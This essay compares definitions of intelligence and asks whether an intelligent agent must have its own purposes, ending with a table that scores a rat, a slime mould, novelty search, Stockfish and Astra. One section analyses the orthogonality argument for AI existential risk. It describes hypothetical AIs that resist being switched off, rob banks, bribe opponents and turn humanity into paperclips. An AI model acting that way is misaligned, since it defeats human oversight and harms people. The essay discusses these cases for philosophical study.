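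In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. One head comes up half the time, so the best guess is always "one", which earns 50 cents a round on average. A machine with its "one" button stuck down earns as much as a player who has worked out the odds and wants the money. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads 80 per cent of the time, the player can learn to guess "two" and earn an average of 64 cents a round, while the stuck machine earns 32. Testing an agent in many environments therefore shows whether it adapts to the rewards. But an agent could adapt because it wanted the rewards or because a learning rule adjusted its responses, and the formula would give the same score either way.

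It would also underrate a clever agent with a different goal. An agent that understood every environment perfectly and always picked the action that brought the least reward would score below one that acted at random, though it might need as much skill as the best agent in the set. Legg and Hutter hint at this when they call the random agent the least intelligent, at least among agents that aren't trying to do badly. A low score therefore has the same ambiguity that Everitt and colleagues tried to remove from their tests of language models.

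Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The kind of intelligence that interests them needs an objective that the agent "actively pursues". This requirement is stricter than their formula, which gives the stuck machine a score whether or not it pursues anything. "Unobservable" also seems too strong. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would have no objective in the world, but a user could observe its intelligence by asking it hard questions. Legg and Hutter could reply that answering is then its objective, but the user would have supplied that objective.

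### When the solver has to want something

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines intelligence in terms of the agent's own purposes. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his rough definition: something is intelligent insofar as its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. The definition belongs to a tradition in which a rational agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total.

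This approach is useful because we often can't recognise a mistake without knowing what the agent wants. A rat that turns away from food may be bad at mazes, or it may have been ill after eating that food. Russell's definition would count the turn as foolish only in the first case, but an experimenter who scored the rat by how much food it reached would count it as a failure in both.

But success at getting what one wants is not always a sign of intelligence. Guan's student thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, describes a pupil who solves a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure, and a man who makes a lot of money because house prices in his neighbourhood happen to rise. Russell's definition can exclude the homeowner, because nothing he perceived made his success likely. The pupil is harder to exclude, because he wants the right answer and uses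 a reliable method to get it. Taken literally, the definition would also count someone as extremely intelligent if they wanted only to lie on a beach and lived next to one. Legg and Hutter exclude both the pupil and the beachgoer by requiring success at many goals. This requirement also makes the agent's own wants much less important, since somebody else will have chosen most of those goals.

Ma and Narayanan argue more directly that motivation belongs in the definition of intelligence. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that anything with all four also satisfies five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, Chollet's, and one by David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests. For example, Wechsler's definition mentions acting purposefully,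 which they say requires motivation.

This makes it plausible that the four properties are enough for intelligence on all five definitions. It doesn't follow that every definition requires motivation, because sufficient conditions need not be necessary. The link to motivation is close in Wechsler's definition and quite loose in Chollet's. Ma and Narayanan say that learning from experience requires some sense of which outcomes are useful. However, AlexNet learned a new skill even though the standard of success was in its developers' training program rather than in AlexNet itself.

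Their best argument is that a system that only predicts has no basis for ranking outcomes as better or worse, and it needs such a ranking to pursue a goal. This seems right, but the ranking can be very simple and come from outside the part that predicts. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess program, a line of ordinary code picks the move that the transformer rates highest. If that line is the program's motivation, the program needs motivation to play chess, but almost none of its skill comes from that line.

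Ma and Narayanan require little more than this. They say that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively, and they treat the ability to create new goals as a feature of human intelligence in particular. So although their definition puts motivation in the agent, an assigned purpose that the agent represents would satisfy it. Levin defines intelligence as reaching the same end by different means, which requires even less, since the observer chooses which end to look for. Dretske requires more, because the system must have learned its behaviour in the right way.

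### The ends of a living thing

Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks an assigned purpose is not enough for true intelligence. According to The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), a review of his book *Birth of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as life's ability "to solve complex problems in a variety of environments for its self-replication". On this view, bacteria and trees are intelligent to some degree, but present AI systems are only "surrogates of human intelligence" because people choose the problems they solve. A truly intelligent AI would need its own goals and would have to solve problems for its own sake.

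This definition is appealing because it explains where success conditions come from when no experimenter sets them. A bacterium that fails to find food dies without dividing, whatever anyone thinks about it. Lee's definition also gives some basis for comparing species, by how complex their problems are and how many environments they can cope with. It therefore avoids the absurd result that Legg and Hutter mention, that bacteria might be the most intelligent living things if we measured intelligence by number of offspring.

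Paul Erdős is a good counterexample to Lee's requirement that solving problems must help the thinker replicate. He had no children, and it is hard to see how asking about sets of whole numbers could have helped him replicate. Lee could say that Erdős used a brain that had evolved because brains like it helped his ancestors reproduce. That is true, but it replaces the requirement that the thinker serve an end now with the requirement that his brain have a function it was selected for.

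Lee's own account of brains makes this a bigger problem. He describes the brain as an agent of the genes that sometimes chases rewards that do them no good, as in addiction. If a brain can be truly intelligent even though natural selection built it to serve the genes, then Lee can't deny that a machine is truly intelligent just because engineers built it to serve people. He would need to point to another difference, such as that events can leave the person with the brain better or worse off.

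Enactivist philosophers hold that a mind grows out of the activity by which a living thing keeps itself going. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) gives a version of this view in which things matter to organisms, but not to machines, because organisms continually produce and repair themselves and depend on their surroundings for the means to do so. In Bruiger's view, a machine that isn't an artificial organism has no intelligence of its own, only that of the people who designed it or use it.

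This is a good account of ends that matter to a system, and it fits the slime mould's need for food. It works less well as a definition of intelligence. Bruiger says that intelligence, biologically, is the ability to survive, and accepts that all living things are therefore successful, and so intelligent, by definition. But this makes it hard to explain how one animal can be cleverer than another that survives just as well.

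The other difficulty is that a system can be given an end that matters without changing how it solves anything. Suppose engineers made a theorem prover pay for its electricity by selling proofs, and gave it robots that repaired its hardware out of the profits. It would then fall apart if it stopped proving theorems, but it might produce the same proofs as before, by the same steps. Bruiger might object that the machine's parts, unlike living cells, don't maintain themselves. Even if they did, the proofs would still be the same. The change gives us a reason to say that the machine now has problems of its own, but hardly a reason to say that it has become better at mathematics.

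*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that because perception, learning and reasoning evolved in creatures with needs, evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals. Thorndike's cats learned to open boxes because they wanted to get out or to eat. But it doesn't show that intelligence can never exist without needs. AlphaZero learned chess from the results of its games without needing anything.

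Other theorists who take evolution seriously extend intelligence beyond living things. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) treats it as a property of all systems, including purely physical ones, while accepting that natural physical systems don't make goals. The minimal form of intelligence then requires no purpose, but the word also applies to rocks and gases, where it explains very little.

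### Finding a problem to solve

Erdős is famous for the problems he posed as well as for those he solved. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) think that definitions of intelligence like Legg and Hutter's leave out the posing of problems. In those definitions, somebody has already separated the agent from its environment and decided what counts as success. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas argue that general intelligence starts earlier, when a problem takes shape.

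They argue that to define a goal is to define a problem, so an intelligence that can only work on given goals isn't fully general. A universal goal that includes all the others wouldn't fix this, because any action that helps with some of them will hinder others. An agent needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently at all, and they think that acquiring one may itself take intelligence. They compare this to a baby learning to talk. Nothing the baby says at first is clear, so it can't start from a clear goal of saying something in particular, but it does learn to speak.

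On this account, intelligence produces purposes, whereas Russell treats them as something the agent already has. The account fits much real work. Before anyone could solve problem 1, Erdős had to notice that sets of numbers without repeated sums raised an interesting question. Scientists and engineers also use much of their skill to decide what to work on.

The account is less convincing as a claim about all intelligence. It would be strange to say that the mathematicians who have answered Erdős's questions showed no intelligence until they posed their own.

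Posing problems is also easy if it doesn't matter which ones. A program could write out millions of statements in Lean that no one has proved or disproved, but nearly all of them would be dull. To pick out the good ones, it would need a standard for which questions are worth asking. If people supplied that standard, the program would again be working towards a given goal. Weinbaum and Veitas would say that the standard can develop along with the agent, as a child's interests do. That may be how it happens in people, but Weinbaum and Veitas concede that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly", and it is hard to see what experiment would show that a machine had this kind of intelligence.

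### One word, two meanings

Müller and Cannon think that a well-known argument about the dangers of AI depends on switching between definitions. They set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

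The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The standard illustration is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have but at a higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They think each premise is true when read in this way. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

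Müller and Cannon object to using the instrumental sense throughout. They point out that programs already play Go better than any person, but are no threat to humanity because they know nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider the wider situation and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realise all that couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult who plays chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent program could think about the wider situation in order to win, but not about whether something matters more than winning.

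Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, and that this includes reflecting on goals. Suppose the paperclip AI asks itself whether protecting ecosystems would be a better aim. The only standard it has at that point for comparing aims is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its present goal. It could change its goal in special cases. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it unless it switched to protecting ecosystems, and offered 10¹⁷ paperclips for switching, it would switch for the sake of the paperclips.

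Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false whenever killing everyone makes no difference to its wins, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe something false. Häggström recognises that this depends on what "bad" means. He leaves open whether some moral claims are true whatever anyone's goals are. If some are, a superintelligent program might discover them, but it would still need some reason to act on them. An anthropologist, for example, can understand a taboo without feeling obliged to observe it.

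The reply seems to answer the charge that the line is arbitrary, since thinking more widely about means doesn't have to change what the means are for. But the reply assumes that the AI has one fixed goal that settles every comparison. GPS had such a goal because a programmer wrote it in. People mostly don't, and whether a trained language model would is an open question. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the AI couldn't see that some other goal was worthier, Häggström answered that an AI which switched for that reason would never have had the paperclip goal. His answer protects the thesis by definition, but it doesn't show how often real systems would have such a goal.

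Müller and Cannon accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. So the dispute is about whether more intelligence would make a system reconsider its aims, and none of the scored definitions can settle that. A high score on Legg and Hutter's formula shows that an agent is good at getting rewards that others have chosen, but not what it would do if it could choose them itself.

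### Five cases

The table applies these definitions to the rat that has learned to press a lever for food, the slime mould in the maze, novelty search, Stockfish, and Astra working on Bloom's list. None of the authors judged all five, so most of the entries are inferences from what they wrote, and some are uncertain. Novelty search scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's formula because it uses reward only to stop when it finds a solution. Chollet's verdict on Astra depends on how much of its skill came from its training data.

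| Account | Where the purpose is | Rat | Slime mould | Novelty search | Stockfish | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's working definition of AI | In the task | Not a computer | Not a computer | Counts as AI | Counts as AI | Counts as AI |
| Intelligence testing | In the test | Needs a test for rats | Needs its own test | Can't take an ordinary test | Can't take an ordinary test | Could score well |
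| Chollet | In the tasks | Yes, it learns new skills | Doubtful | Low, since it needs thousands of trials for one maze | No, it doesn't learn from its games | Unclear |
| Legg and Hutter | In the environment's rewards | Some | Low | Low | Very low, since it plays only chess | Probably the highest of the five |
| Russell | In the agent | Yes, if it wants the food | Only if needing food counts as wanting it | Not at leaving the maze | Yes, at chess | Yes, if an assigned goal counts as a want |
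| Ma and Narayanan | In the agent, though others may assign it | Yes | Doubtful | No, it has no grasp of causes | No, it doesn't learn from its games | Possibly |
| Lee, and Bruiger | In the living thing | Yes | Yes | No, the intelligence is its makers' | No, the intelligence is its makers' | No, the intelligence is its makers' |
| Weinbaum and Veitas | In what intelligence produces | Yes, as its own aims develop | Possibly | Doubtful, since people chose what counts as new | No, people set the problem | Not on problems that Bloom chose |
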